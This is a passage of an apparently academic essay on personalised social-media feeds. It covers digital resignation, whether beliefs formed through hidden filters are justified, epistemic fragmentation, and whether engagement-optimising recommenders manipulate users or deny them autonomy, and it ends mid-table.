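People who stay may stop trying to change anything. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information digital companies have about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness.

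An American telephone survey of 1,506 adult internet users measured resignation with two statements. According to Taipei Times' *Should consumers be able to control how companies collect and use their personal data?* (2015), 84% agreed that they wanted more control over what marketers could learn about them, and 65% that they had come to accept having little control. Penn Today's *Penn Study* reports that 58% agreed with both, which the researchers counted as resignation. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% would agree with both (0.84 × 0.65). The survey therefore shows that many people hold both views, but gives little sign that the views are connected. Respondents who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to trade their data for a discount, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain why people give data away.

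The survey covered marketers rather than feeds, and was conducted only once. Meng, Liu and colleagues (*From Neglect to Resignation*, 2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China up to four times between 2014 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four interviews, 20 went through the same three stages. At first they accepted requests for access to their data because apps seemed to need it. Then they noticed that their behaviour affected the advertisements and recommendations they saw, and tried to limit this. By 2023 they were still worried but had mostly given up.

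Thirteen participants described trying to disrupt the profiles platforms had of them, for example by swiping quickly past recommendations or deleting their search history. One kept reinstalling Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Another realised that even the time they spent on a page seemed to count, and said that trying to control this would leave no room for living. A third had avoided speaking to an AI assistant to limit what it learned, but soon decided that one less voice message made no difference.

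These people rarely saw an attempt clearly fail. The person who reinstalled Douyin thought the recommendations did change. Another participant, who split conversations with an assistant across several windows, felt that the AI still knew everything but admitted having no clear evidence that splitting them was useless.

People may give up on something that works when nobody can see the result of an attempt. Suppose the cyclist thinks there is a 50% chance that tapping "not interested" does anything. If it works, she notices a change after only 20% of taps, because feeds vary so much anyway. If it doesn't, she still thinks she notices one after 10%. After four taps without a visible change, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to about 38%. Even if the button works, there is a 41% chance that she will notice no change in four taps (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If she then stops tapping, she gets no more evidence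 that could change her mind.

Meng and colleagues did not test whether failed attempts cause resignation. During the study, AI assistants spread, China passed a privacy law and the participants grew older, any of which could have affected their attitudes. One participant believed from the first interview that the problem couldn't be solved, so failed attempts during the study can't explain that person's view. Three others were still protecting their data in 2023, one after identity theft, though all three found it a heavy burden.

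The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment, described by Sigerson and colleagues, in which Bing deliberately made some people's search results less relevant. At first those people worked harder to complete the same tasks by refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This is good evidence that poor results drive people away, but Bing's records wouldn't show whether they had switched to a rival or stopped looking things up.

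A direct test for feeds could give half the participants a working "show me less" button and the other half an identical button that did nothing. A month later, everyone would get a working button in a new app. If the second group used it less than the first, that would show that their earlier failures had taught them to stop trying.

Tiredness can also make people stop, even if they think their efforts work. One of Meng and colleagues' participants thought they should delete their browsing history but sometimes forgot when tired. Researchers use the term "algorithm fatigue" for weariness with constant or repetitive recommendations. Much of the research is surveys asking a few hundred students or other young people how repetitive their recommendations are, how tired they feel and how often they resist. People who report more repetition tend to report more fatigue and more resistance. But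 someone exhausted by exams might give high ratings to everything, and a single survey can't rule this out. For *Decomposing User Resistance to Algorithms on Social Media*, Zhou, Hu and Luo (2025) interviewed 45 social media users about resisting recommenders that learn from them. They describe their findings as preliminary.

### No longer looking for information

Personalisation can discourage people from exploring what interests them. One of Meng and colleagues' participants hesitated to search for certain things because related recommendations would keep appearing. Another had stopped pressing "like" on interesting history videos because a phone full of history might get in the way of studying for a different subject.

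Personalisation can also make looking for information seem unnecessary. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* followed accounts she liked but had no interest in remembering their names, because the algorithm would show her their posts anyway. This resembles the belief that people will come across important news without looking for it, but relying on the algorithm for something like cooking videos saves effort and does little harm.

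Many people also avoid news for reasons unrelated to feeds, such as distress, distrust of journalists or lack of time. Someone who finds news distressing will probably also switch off the radio, while someone who distrusts one newspaper may search harder for another source. Someone who has come to rely on a feed may instead stop searching but still read the news that appears there. A survey that measures only how much news people see would not distinguish between these groups.

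The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of search to reach news at 45% and of social media at 43%. Since the same person can use both, these figures don't show how many people have replaced search with social media. The institute adds that much of this traffic leads to shallow engagement with the news, which could equally reflect too much trust in the feed or a lack of time.

Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* describes an experiment in which people who deactivated their accounts were less up to date on the news. Facebook had evidently been giving them news that they didn't fully replace. They may have lost the habit of looking for it, or never had it.

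In the sleep-reminder experiment, current affairs and news made up 0.61% of the videos the platform recommended to the comparison group. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share in the reminder group was about 1.3% lower in relative terms. For someone who receives 400 videos a day, that is roughly one fewer news video a month. On average, the change was too small to turn many people away from the news, though similar changes might add up over years.

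None of this evidence isolates the effect of personalisation on whether people look for news. Researchers could test this by comparing personalised and shared rankings that contained the same amount of news, and recording how often people searched for more. They would also need to ask about mood, trust and free time beforehand, to see whether the ranking had different effects on people who already avoided the news.

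### Using a feed heavily without judging it

Feeds can make people dependent and also make them withdraw, because opening an app and judging what it shows are separate activities. Scrolling brings some enjoyment straight away. Judging whether a feed is any good takes effort, and that effort is less worthwhile for someone who believes that nothing they do will change the feed. If the cyclist comes to believe this, she has less reason to evaluate her feed but just as much reason to keep scrolling.

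If she stops tapping "not interested", her feed could also get worse. X's model might still predict her dislike from her past taps, but it would have less new evidence.

People can give up on changing a feed without believing what it shows. The cyclist may be cynical about why a post appeared and still check whether its accident figures are right. Or she may have stopped checking because she is tired or thinks every source is equally bad. Her hours on the app would look the same in each case, so researchers need to measure separately how much people use a feed, whether they try to influence it and whether they check what they read.

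### When leaving is a good decision

People can sensibly decide they are better off without a recommender even if they don't understand how it works. They can notice that they sleep badly after using it, or that they seldom remember anything they watched. Newport reports that people who deactivated Facebook said they were happier and less anxious, and that they spent some of the freed time on rewarding offline activities. Someone who weighs these benefits against being less up to date on the news, and decides to leave, is using their agency well. If they also start reading a local paper, they may end up better informed than before.

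Leaving is harder where people rely on a few apps for most of daily life. In China, people use the same app for messages, payments and transport, and one of Meng and colleagues' participants said nobody could realistically do without apps altogether. In such places, continued use is weak evidence that people accept how an app treats them.

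## Why a belief is weaker when its filter is hidden

Suppose the cycle lane in the cyclist's town has made the road safer, and she believes this because ten posts in her feed said so. A study that counted false beliefs would not include hers. But if a neighbour asked how she knew, she would have a poor answer, because she has no idea what the feed left out. Philosophers would say her belief is true but may not be justified, meaning her grounds for it may not be good enough.

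Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, argue that hidden personalisation weakens people's beliefs in this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, by doing what they could in their situation to reach a true and rational belief.
2. Someone who bases a judgment on information is typically responsible for finding out, as far as practicable, whether it is biased or incomplete.
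3. When a company hides how it personalises results, users can't check this directly. They can't see why the results appear in that order, what the system excluded or what was never in its database.
4. A belief that rests mostly on such results is therefore less justified than it would be if the user knew how the filter worked or had also used other sources.
5. Other sources are usually easy to find, so a user who relies on filtered results alone usually hasn't done enough.

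The first step comes from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Miller and Record illustrate what it requires with the example of phoning a colleague to ask whether a letter has arrived. The colleague should look through the incoming mail before answering, but nobody would blame her for missing a letter that had slipped behind a desk. Technology changes what people can reasonably be expected to do. Judges at the first modern Olympics decided sprint races by eye, but once photo-finish cameras became available, judging a close race by eye was no longer good enough.

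If the cyclist had no source except her feed, she couldn't make the check she needs, just as a physicist can't confirm some theories without a more powerful particle accelerator. She would have done nothing wrong, but she should suspend judgment or settle for a more modest belief, such as "according to my feed, the lane works". In reality she could look up the council's accident figures. If she doesn't, her belief is poorly justified because she skipped an easy check. Miller and Record think this is the usual case.

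Their conclusion concerns only whether people would be better off if they could see how the filters worked, not whether people would know more without Facebook or Google. They also accept that some beliefs need little checking. The cyclist can learn from her feed that a friend has bought a new bicycle without wondering what the feed left out.

### What other theories of justification leave out

Miller and Record think the main theories of justification have trouble explaining why a hidden filter matters. According to evidentialism, justification depends only on the evidence a person has. The cyclist took ten filtered posts for a fair sample and became 92% confident, when the posts supported about 51% confidence. If she had never heard of ranking, nothing in her evidence pointed to a filter, so an evidentialist would have to call her confidence justified, which Miller and Record find too generous.

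The evidentialists Conee and Feldman reply that failing to look for more evidence can be imprudent or immoral, but doesn't make a belief less justified. They apply this to Kornblith's example of a conceited young physicist who presents a theory to his colleagues and is too absorbed in admiring it to hear a senior colleague's criticism. His evidence hasn't changed, so on their view his belief is as justified as before. Kornblith says the belief isn't justified, because the physicist ignored people who could have shown him his mistake, and Miller and Record agree.

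I expect most people to agree with Kornblith about the physicist, but the cyclist's case is less clear. The physicist's critic was in the room, whereas nothing in a feed shows a user that an objection exists. The dispute also matters less once the cyclist learns that her feed is selective, because that fact is then part of her evidence and evidentialists too would say she should be less confident.

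Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Miller and Record imagine two people with equally good minds who type the same words into Google and get different results. If the process includes only what happens in their heads, the theory can't explain why one ends up with a better-justified belief. If it includes the search engine, reliabilists have to say where the thinker stops and the environment begins, which is difficult.

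Theories of testimony focus on whether a speaker is sincere and competent. All ten posts about the lane could come from honest neighbours who know the road well, and the cyclist would still be misled if the feed had hidden posts from neighbours who disagreed. It also makes little sense to ask whether a ranking algorithm is sincere.

### Newspapers, thermometers and the burden of checking

Newspaper readers don't know how editors choose stories either, but Miller and Record cite Pariser's point that a personalised filter differs from a newspaper because it is individual, invisible and involuntary. Pariser, who is liberal, noticed that his conservative friends had gradually disappeared from his Facebook feed, though he had never asked for that. Miller and Record add, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that newspapers check facts before publishing, which leaves readers less to check themselves.

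The reply about fact-checking is weaker, because a feed can consist entirely of well-checked newspaper articles and still be one-sided. The reply about visibility is better, because other people can warn a reader about a newspaper's slant but not about the slant of a feed they have never seen.

A harder objection is that people trust thermometers without knowing how they work, so it isn't obvious why they would need to understand a filter that reliably selected accurate and representative posts. Miller and Record reply that there is no good reason to expect real filters to do this, since companies competing for attention tend to prefer interesting and comforting posts. They add that reliabilists could accept a duty of responsible inquiry, because people who inquire responsibly would tend to form their beliefs reliably.

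This leaves open the case of a filter that really is good. Thermometers have an advantage over feeds because laboratories have tested them and anyone can compare two. A user may not need to understand a filter if somebody trustworthy has tested it. Miller and Record seem to allow for this, since they say experts could judge when filtered results are good enough if companies opened their algorithms to scrutiny. If so, secrecy does the most harm when it stops everyone from testing the filter, and an individual user's ignorance matters less.

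Miller and Record also respond to the worry that the duty asks too much of people. They reply that nobody has to do more than is practicable, and that their suggestions are easy to follow. A person who mostly reads blogs can look at the headlines on major news sites now and then. A Facebook user can visit the profiles of friends who seldom appear in the feed, which may also make the feed show those friends more often.

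Many people don't know that their results are filtered, so they have no reason to take even these steps. Miller and Record answer that ignorance can be blameworthy and typically is in this case. They say that when someone asks how you know something, it normally isn't good enough to reply that you read it on the first site Google listed.

Smart and Shadbolt, in *The World Wide Web*, doubt that personalised search does as much damage as philosophers have assumed. They cite a 2011 study in which 48% of search queries seemed to come from users looking for a particular website they already knew. They add that people belong to many overlapping social networks, which bring them other information. Both points mean that fewer beliefs depend on a hidden filter, but neither applies to someone who knows about the cycle lane only from her feed.

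### When a hidden filter excuses a false belief

Millar is more forgiving than Miller and Record, arguing in *The Information Environment and Blameworthy Beliefs* that many people who pick up outlandish false beliefs on social media deserve little or no blame for them. They may have failed in a duty to check, but they have an excuse. One excuse is that the duty is too hard to expect people to fulfil. Few of us read the terms of use before installing software, for example, and we deserve less blame for this than if the document were short and clear. Another excuse is ignorance, provided it isn't the person's own fault.

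Millar thinks that adding mainstream news, as Miller and Record recommend, won't be enough, because the evening news doesn't discuss most of the false claims that circulate online. Users would have to look into nearly every controversial claim themselves. Repetition makes this harder because it makes false claims more believable. In a Yale study that Millar describes, people saw an invented headline that Donald Trump would ban television shows that promote "gay activity". The first time they saw it, 5% believed it, and the second time, 10% did.

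The excuse from ignorance is less secure. Millar argues that one-sided information makes people so confident that they don't realise they need to check. But the young physicist was confident too, and confidence alone doesn't seem to excuse him. The excuse therefore depends on whether ordinary users ought to know how selective their feeds are. Millar reasonably says they can't be expected to become experts in psychology and information technology. But people don't need expertise to learn that feeds are filtered, and the excuse should weaken as this becomes common knowledge. Millar also assumes that users rarely see evidence against what they believe, but users of X often see and answer posts they disagree with.

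Even people who try to check may encounter another filter. De Villiers-Botha's *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation* extends Millar's argument to Google Search, where most people would go to verify something. Google uses more than 200 signals to rank results, and users can't tell which of them affected a given page. In one experiment the paper cites, new user profiles with different browsing histories received Google News results that leaned towards their apparent politics. But researchers disagree about how much personalisation changes search results in general, and Google denies that it personalises rankings.

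Suppose the cyclist thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and looks for a refutation. If the claim were false, an independent search would find a refutation 80% of the time, but a search slanted towards her existing views would find one only 30% of the time. Neither would find a refutation of a true claim. If she finds nothing, the claim is 83% likely to be true after the independent search (1 ÷ 1.2) but only 59% likely after the slanted one (1 ÷ 1.7). If she can't tell which kind of search she has made, she doesn't know how much finding nothing should reassure her.

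An excuse makes a person less blameworthy for a belief but doesn't make the belief better supported. So although Millar disagrees with Miller and Record about whom to blame, both can be right that hidden filters leave people with weak beliefs. Millar compares users to drivers in a country with no traffic laws. We wouldn't blame individual drivers for the inevitable crashes, but we would blame the state, or the citizens together, for not making the roads safe. On this view, companies and governments have less of an excuse than users, because they have the knowledge and power to change how information spreads.

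### What individual tailoring adds

Personalisation might help a community learn. Smart and Shadbolt suggest that a filter that keeps people reading about different things may make each person more biased while helping the group explore more ideas. For example, half a town might read mostly about the benefits of cycle lanes and the other half about their costs. But the town learns from this only if people later compare what they have read, and individual tailoring makes comparison harder.

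Filters don't always isolate people in this way. *Disoriented and alone in the “experience machine”* (2021), an article about Netflix, gives the example of seeing an obscure film at an arthouse cinema. The visitor knowingly chose a narrow selection, and the nearly empty room shows how few people share that choice. A queue for a Korean thriller next door shows what others are watching. The article argues that people need such comparisons to understand both their own point of view and the world.

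In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues study what happens when people can't make these comparisons. They define a personal context as the facts about a person and the content that person sees. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people's personal contexts are hidden from one another.

Advertising regulators have long relied on complaints, which mostly come from people who aren't themselves at risk. For example, a teacher might report an advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If it appears in a local newspaper with 10,000 adult readers, and one in a thousand of them would recognise the problem and complain, the regulator can expect about ten complaints. Now suppose the same advertisement is shown online, only to 2,000 anxious teenagers. The teacher would still object to it but never sees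 it. If each teenager has a one in 10,000 chance of complaining, the chance that the regulator receives even one complaint is about 18%.

Telling each teenager why she is seeing the advertisement wouldn't replace the teacher, because the teenager may not realise that it exploits her. It is even harder for someone to notice that she never sees advertisements for well-paid jobs, because nothing on her screen shows that they are missing. Milano and colleagues distinguish this problem from a filter bubble, since a person could see a wide variety of advertisements and still not know what others see. They want the public to be able to see some of what other people are shown, although this could conflict with privacy.

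People who can't compare experiences may also fail to develop words for them. Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents people from understanding something important that happens to them. Her example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood came to understand what had happened to her after speaking to Lin Farley, who had discussed unwanted advances with students in a seminar at Cornell. Those discussions eventually led to the term.

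Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling takes away opportunities for such conversations. Facebook, for example, groups users by similarities found by software, which often match no familiar social category. Suppose a system finds that people who scroll after midnight and linger on videos about debt are likely to accept expensive loans, and fills their feeds with loan offers. Each of them may assume that everyone gets these offers. They don't know one another and have no name for what they have in common. Even describing the complaint would be hard, because nobody thinks of people who scroll after midnight as a group that companies can discriminate against.

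Milano and Prunkl separate this missing concept from two other problems. In the first, the people affected have a useful concept that those in charge don't adopt, as when a platform moderates posts using categories that its users can't change. In the second, everyone has the concept, but the victim can't tell that it applies. For example, a woman who sees only low-paid job advertisements knows what sex discrimination is but can't see which advertisements men are shown.

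Most of the documented cases they describe are of this last kind. In one study, setting a profile's gender to female on Google's advertising settings page led to fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. An American healthcare algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Scientists discovered both problems and already had the concept of discrimination to describe them. A missing concept is harder to document because, as Milano and Prunkl note, people can often recognise such a gap only in retrospect.

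Fragmentation affects nearly everyone who uses personalised services, so calling it an injustice requires a further argument. Milano and Prunkl argue that it most harms groups that already suffer discrimination, because it hides new cases of discrimination from them. They also accept that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of such groups to find one another. The black Netflix users in Brown's account did notice a pattern in their recommendations, though it helped that race is a familiar category.

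### What users know about their feeds

How far people's ignorance of a filter excuses them depends partly on how easily they could have found out about it. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, 25 of whom (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. They thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough.

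The researchers then showed participants all their friends' recent posts next to the ones that had appeared in their feeds. Seven of the unaware participants had assumed that friends who never appeared didn't post. Some had thought a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. They had drawn false conclusions about their relationships because they took a filtered feed as a fair record of their friends' behaviour.

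People didn't seem to learn about the filter from years of using Facebook, since participants who knew about it hadn't been members noticeably longer than those who didn't. Those who knew did use the site more actively. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and several said they had become suspicious after seeing statistics on how many people each post reached. None of the six people who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew. This counts against Miller and Record's claim that such ignorance is typically blameworthy, at least for 2015, because ordinary use gave people little reason to suspect a filter.

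Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, partly because it had removed many posts that didn't concern them. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up message, and 83% of those said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some had become choosier about what they liked, and one had stopped using the site. The sample was small and local, so the 62.5% is not a reliable estimate of awareness today.

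More recent research mostly concerns people's informal explanations of how feeds work, which researchers call folk theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, another study of 40 Facebook users, had already found ten such theories. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults suspected that popularity and advertising influenced their feeds. Those who were most satisfied tended to credit themselves. One said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content", although this person also thought advertising might play a part.

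Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) thought of their feeds as mirrors that could leak personal information through their recommendations, and also thought that feeds exploited their interactions. Both theories are partly true, since recommendations depend on what a person has done. But neither would help someone work out which posts about a cycle lane are missing.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation for why folk theories go wrong. To predict an algorithm well, people need a theory that comes to mind easily, is simple enough to use and matches what the algorithm does. In the study, users relied overwhelmingly on easily noticed features, even when this made their theories much less accurate, and some were very confident in wrong theories. The paper also argues that even an extremely complex algorithm can be predictable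 if a good simple theory of it exists. Complexity is therefore not a complete excuse for failing to explain an algorithm to its users.

### Whether knowing about a filter is enough

Miller and Record say that users don't need to know the details of a filter, only that bias is possible and that they must guard against it. They compare this to statistics, where researchers can partly correct for a measurement error without knowing its cause. But researchers usually need repeated measurements or a known standard for comparison to do that, and a feed provides neither.

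Experiments also suggest that knowing about a filter is often not enough to correct for it. Many of Enke's participants failed to do so even though they knew the filter's exact rule. Millar cites a 1996 study in which people who had heard only one side were more confident, even when they knew it was only one side. Zhong and Deng found in their study of reviews that telling people about a filter can also make them doubt sound information.

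To correct for a filter, the cyclist would need to know which posts it favours and how strongly. A wrong theory of the filter can mislead her more than having no theory. Suppose she believes that the platform hides posts supporting cycle lanes, when her feed favours them. She would give each supportive post extra weight because she thinks others like it were hidden. If she assumed the right strength of filtering but the wrong direction, the same ten posts would make her about 99% confident that the lane works, compared with 92% if she had never heard of filters. She would do better to look up the council's accident figures, which she can use without knowing how her feed is filtered.

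## What is wrong with treating a user as a variable to optimise

Even if the cyclist looks up the accident figures and forms a well-supported belief about the lane, she may still object to how the company chose her posts. Critics often express this objection by saying that platforms treat users as variables to optimise. But a hospital does something similar when it predicts which patients will miss their appointments and sends them reminders to raise attendance, and few patients mind.

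### One feed described twice

Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, describe what the phrase means in a recommender that uses reinforcement learning. A software agent acts on an environment, and the environment consists of users. The agent observes a state, which is whatever it has recorded about the user so far. It then takes an action by choosing what to show, and receives a reward such as a click or a minute of viewing. From many such rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

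r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first item and T is the number of items. X's ranking score resembles a one-step version of this sum, since it adds up the weighted reactions that X expects from showing one post.

The software varies the post, using the cyclist's current state to predict her response and trying to increase that response. Nothing in the calculation represents what she is trying to do, except as far as her clicks reveal it. The software may even show her a post it predicts will do badly, because her reaction will improve its later predictions. Greene and colleagues see this as the end of a long change. Early recommenders asked people what they liked, later ones recorded what people did, and the newest adjust what people see to steer what they do next.

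But a feed could use the same software to serve an objective the cyclist wrote herself. Suppose she asks for posts that help her understand road safety, and marks the ones she finds useful. Two posts could go at the top of her feed, one with the council's accident figures and one calling for a ban on cyclists. The probabilities are invented, and the weight of 5 is the one X assigned to replies in August.

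| | Accident figures | Ban cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that she marks it useful | 30% | 4% |
| Company's objective: 5 points per reply | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Her objective: 1 point per useful post | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The second feed differs from the first because she chose its objective, can read it and can reject it. Prediction can't be what is wrong with the first feed, since both predict her behaviour and try to raise a number that depends on it. The second feed can also show her a reason to read the post at the top, which is that it has the accident figures she asked for. The first can at most show her that people with her history tend to reply to posts like this one, which explains why the post is there but gives her no reason to read it.

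### Hidden influence

On one account, the first feed is wrong because it manipulates her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which takes away their options, usually happen in the open. A psychiatrist would be manipulating people by showing an advertisement to those who seem depressed, at the hours when they seem to feel worst, but not by showing it to people looking for a psychiatrist.

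Much of this applies to the cyclist. The post about banning cyclists reaches her because she argues when she is angry, and she would struggle to find out why she sees it. She may spend the evening arguing when she had meant to fix her brakes, and so pursue an end she didn't choose. Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people this way and also by making them act for reasons that aren't really their own.

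It can be hard to show that anybody intended a feed's effect on a user. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who is learning French in the evenings. Her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her life, then an advertisement for concert tickets, which she buys. The algorithm has learned that this sequence works on people like her. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and even more about whether an algorithm can. Each employee may truthfully say that they never planned this.

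Graff therefore compares the company to a landlord whose building collapses on the tenants. We can blame the landlord without proving that the landlord wanted it to fall. On this view, influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk is wrong if the company could have refrained from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. Autonomy here requires that people can act for good reasons and that their choices fit their longer-term commitments. Alice may have had a good reason to go to the concert, but she won't learn French if her feed draws her out every time she feels insecure.

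This risk is plausible for two reasons. Training an algorithm to raise viewing time rewards whatever keeps people watching, whether it gives them a reason or plays on their mood. The algorithms may also detect moods quite precisely. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 reportedly described working out when teenagers felt insecure or useless, although the company denied using this to target advertisements. Graff offers such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often feeds undermine anyone's plans. Still, the comparison with negligence improves on the manipulation account, because it doesn't let a company escape blame by showing that nobody meant any harm.

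Manipulation doesn't have to be covert. A viewer may know exactly why the next video starts by itself and watch it anyway. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue for this reason in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that people can manipulate one another openly.

### Losing autonomy and being denied respect

Some of these disputes arise because "autonomy" has more than one meaning. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish descriptive autonomy, whether someone actually governs themselves, from normative autonomy, their right to be treated as someone who can. A site designed to trick its visitors violates that right even if experienced visitors see through the trick and choose as they would have anyway. Someone misled by fake news may fail to make an informed choice but still has the right to have others respect their choices.

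Descriptive autonomy also has an inner and an outer side. On internalist views, people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own. Externalist views require them to respond to reasons that would make sense to others too. Bonicalzi and colleagues think recommenders can threaten both sides through manipulation. Sorting people into categories can threaten the inner side by changing how they see themselves. For example, someone who once enjoyed a few arguments about traffic may come to see herself as an arguer. Recommenders can also threaten the outer side by spreading falsehoods or by showing people so much of the same thing that they get out of practice at questioning it.

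Recommenders can also support autonomy in each of these respects. They clear away irrelevant options, point people to trustworthy sources and sometimes describe a person's tastes better than the person could. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that nobody's choices are free of outside influence, so a feed doesn't undermine autonomy merely by influencing people. They worry most about feeds that exploit people's weaknesses to serve someone else's interests.

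### What users could endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* that algorithmic systems wrong people by putting them in circumstances they can't reasonably endorse, or by withholding information they are owed. They prefer not to base this argument on manipulation, because no definition of manipulation covers every example.

Part of their argument concerns domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. They describe a woman who may vote only if her husband agrees. He always agrees, but she is still not free, because her vote depends on his goodwill. The cyclist's position is similar in that X changed the weight of "not interested" between August and December without needing her agreement, and could change it again at any time. On this view, she has some grounds for complaint even when the weights suit her.

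The comparison has limits, since the user can read a newspaper or close the app, while the wife has no other way to vote. How serious the complaint is depends on what people use a feed for. Someone who watches cooking videos could reasonably endorse a ranking based on watch time, and the company owes them little, if any, explanation of it. A company owes more to someone who relies on its feed to follow an election. On this account, the same formula can be harmless in one feed and objectionable in another.

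### Persons who can explain themselves

Greene and colleagues argue that the capacity for conscious self-determination makes someone a person, and they object that the language of controllers and controlled systems has no place for this capacity. In one of their examples, software adjusts the direction of a model's gaze in an advertisement, in real time, to guide where people look and click, and viewers respond without ever considering whether to.

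A person can also explain her own behaviour. The cyclist could say that she replied because she was furious and never wants to see such a post again. She might be wrong, but her explanation is relevant evidence, and a formula that gives every reply 5 points takes no account of it. When someone complains that a company has treated her as a variable, this failure to consider her own explanation seems to be the most natural reading of what she means.

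The objection is strongest against a feed that gives users no way to say what they valued, and weaker against one that collects their answers and acts on them. A defender might reply that all models leave things out, and that a doctor's risk score also omits what a patient thinks of her own symptoms. The omission matters less there because a good doctor also talks to the patient and may set the score aside.

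Coeckelbergh focuses more narrowly on people's control over revising their beliefs. He compares a feed to a nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. Claire's feed reinforces the racist beliefs she was raised with, so keeping them takes little or no effort, while revising them takes work. She wants to become someone who doesn't think that way, so the feed also obstructs a change in who she is. Coeckelbergh doesn't require people to question everything; a man in a tender moment with his partner, for example, doesn't need to examine whether he loves her.

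This describes well what Claire loses, but not who has wronged her. Her relatives also made the belief hard to give up, and they may have been sincere. Holding a company responsible requires adding something like Graff's point about negligence, that the company could have foreseen and avoided the effect.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that everyone influences other people's behaviour. Editors decide what goes on the front page, teachers choose books to change how pupils think, and supermarkets put sweets next to the till. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks influencing people is wrong in itself. But the comparison with teachers is weaker, because they aim at the pupil's own learning and can usually explain why they chose a book. The supermarket is a closer match, but that doesn't justify the feed. Susser and colleagues say that even a cafeteria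 that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, while a nutrition label isn't. Perhaps the supermarket does a milder version of what the feed does, since it offers everyone the same sweets and doesn't record who gave in last week.

A second defence is that users agreed to the feed and can leave. This is a good defence for an adult who knows roughly how X ranks posts, could switch to the chronological feed, and prefers For You. It is much weaker where people depend on one app for messages and payments, or have agreed to terms they never read. Even well-informed consent has limits. Benn and Lazar argue that individual consent does little to justify the power these systems give companies over whole populations. The cyclist can accept a feed's effects on herself, but she can't accept them on behalf of a neighbour who has never opened the app and must live with the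 same election result.

Companies may also say that they respect people by giving them what they choose, instead of what critics think they should want. This defence succeeds to the extent that users can correct what the system has concluded from their behaviour. It would be rather patronising to ignore what people watch because they once said they preferred something more serious, but treating their behaviour as conclusive isn't especially respectful either. A waiter who brings a regular customer "the usual" shows respect because the customer can ask for something else.

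The most serious challenge is that the influence may be too weak to matter. Benn and Lazar review evidence that targeted advertising seldom changes what any one person does, and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. Advertisers have always exploited people's biases, so tailored advertising isn't very different. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also uses research on advertising and attention to reject the argument that users have little or no control over such influence.

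Benn and Lazar add that manipulation with little chance of success, even if it succeeds, wrongs its target much less than manipulation that was bound to work. If someone tries to manipulate you against the odds and fails, you have only a small complaint. If the same attempt succeeds by luck, your complaint is larger, but not enormously so, because the manipulator did exactly the same thing.

That seems right for a single advertisement, but a feed has another chance to influence someone every evening. If each evening had a 0.1% chance of changing someone's mind, and the evenings were independent, the chance over 1,000 evenings would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Benn and Lazar note that repeated exposures aren't independent, since a person who ignores an advertisement once will probably ignore it again. The true figure could therefore be far lower, although a feed changes what it shows when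 something fails.

Small effects can also add up across people. If a message persuades one in 200 voters to switch sides, then among a million voters it moves 5,000 votes and changes the margin by 10,000. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They think it doesn't gravely wrong the individual voters, and that its main danger is giving a few people so much power over the rest. Merely believing that it works can do damage too, because people stop arguing in good faith with fellow citizens they think are under someone's control.

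They accept, however, that people have suffered a serious form of manipulation if a recommender has greatly distorted their view of the world, and that feeds lead users to human manipulators who do worse. So this defence covers much ordinary advertising, and probably most of what a feed does on a given evening, but it doesn't cover the people whom a feed affects most or address the question of power.

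### A recommender that secretly teaches

So far the company has pursued something other than the cyclist's good. Suppose it secretly changes its objective to increasing users' knowledge of public affairs. After a year she answers 70% of questions about road safety correctly, up from 50%. She is pleased to be so well informed but doesn't know how it happened.

It matters how the system managed this. It might have moved unreliable posts down her feed. Or it might have learned that she reads to the end only when she is annoyed, and picked accurate posts written in a tone that annoys her. The accounts seem to imply the following:

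| Account | Moving unreliable posts down | Using her annoyance |
|---|---|---|
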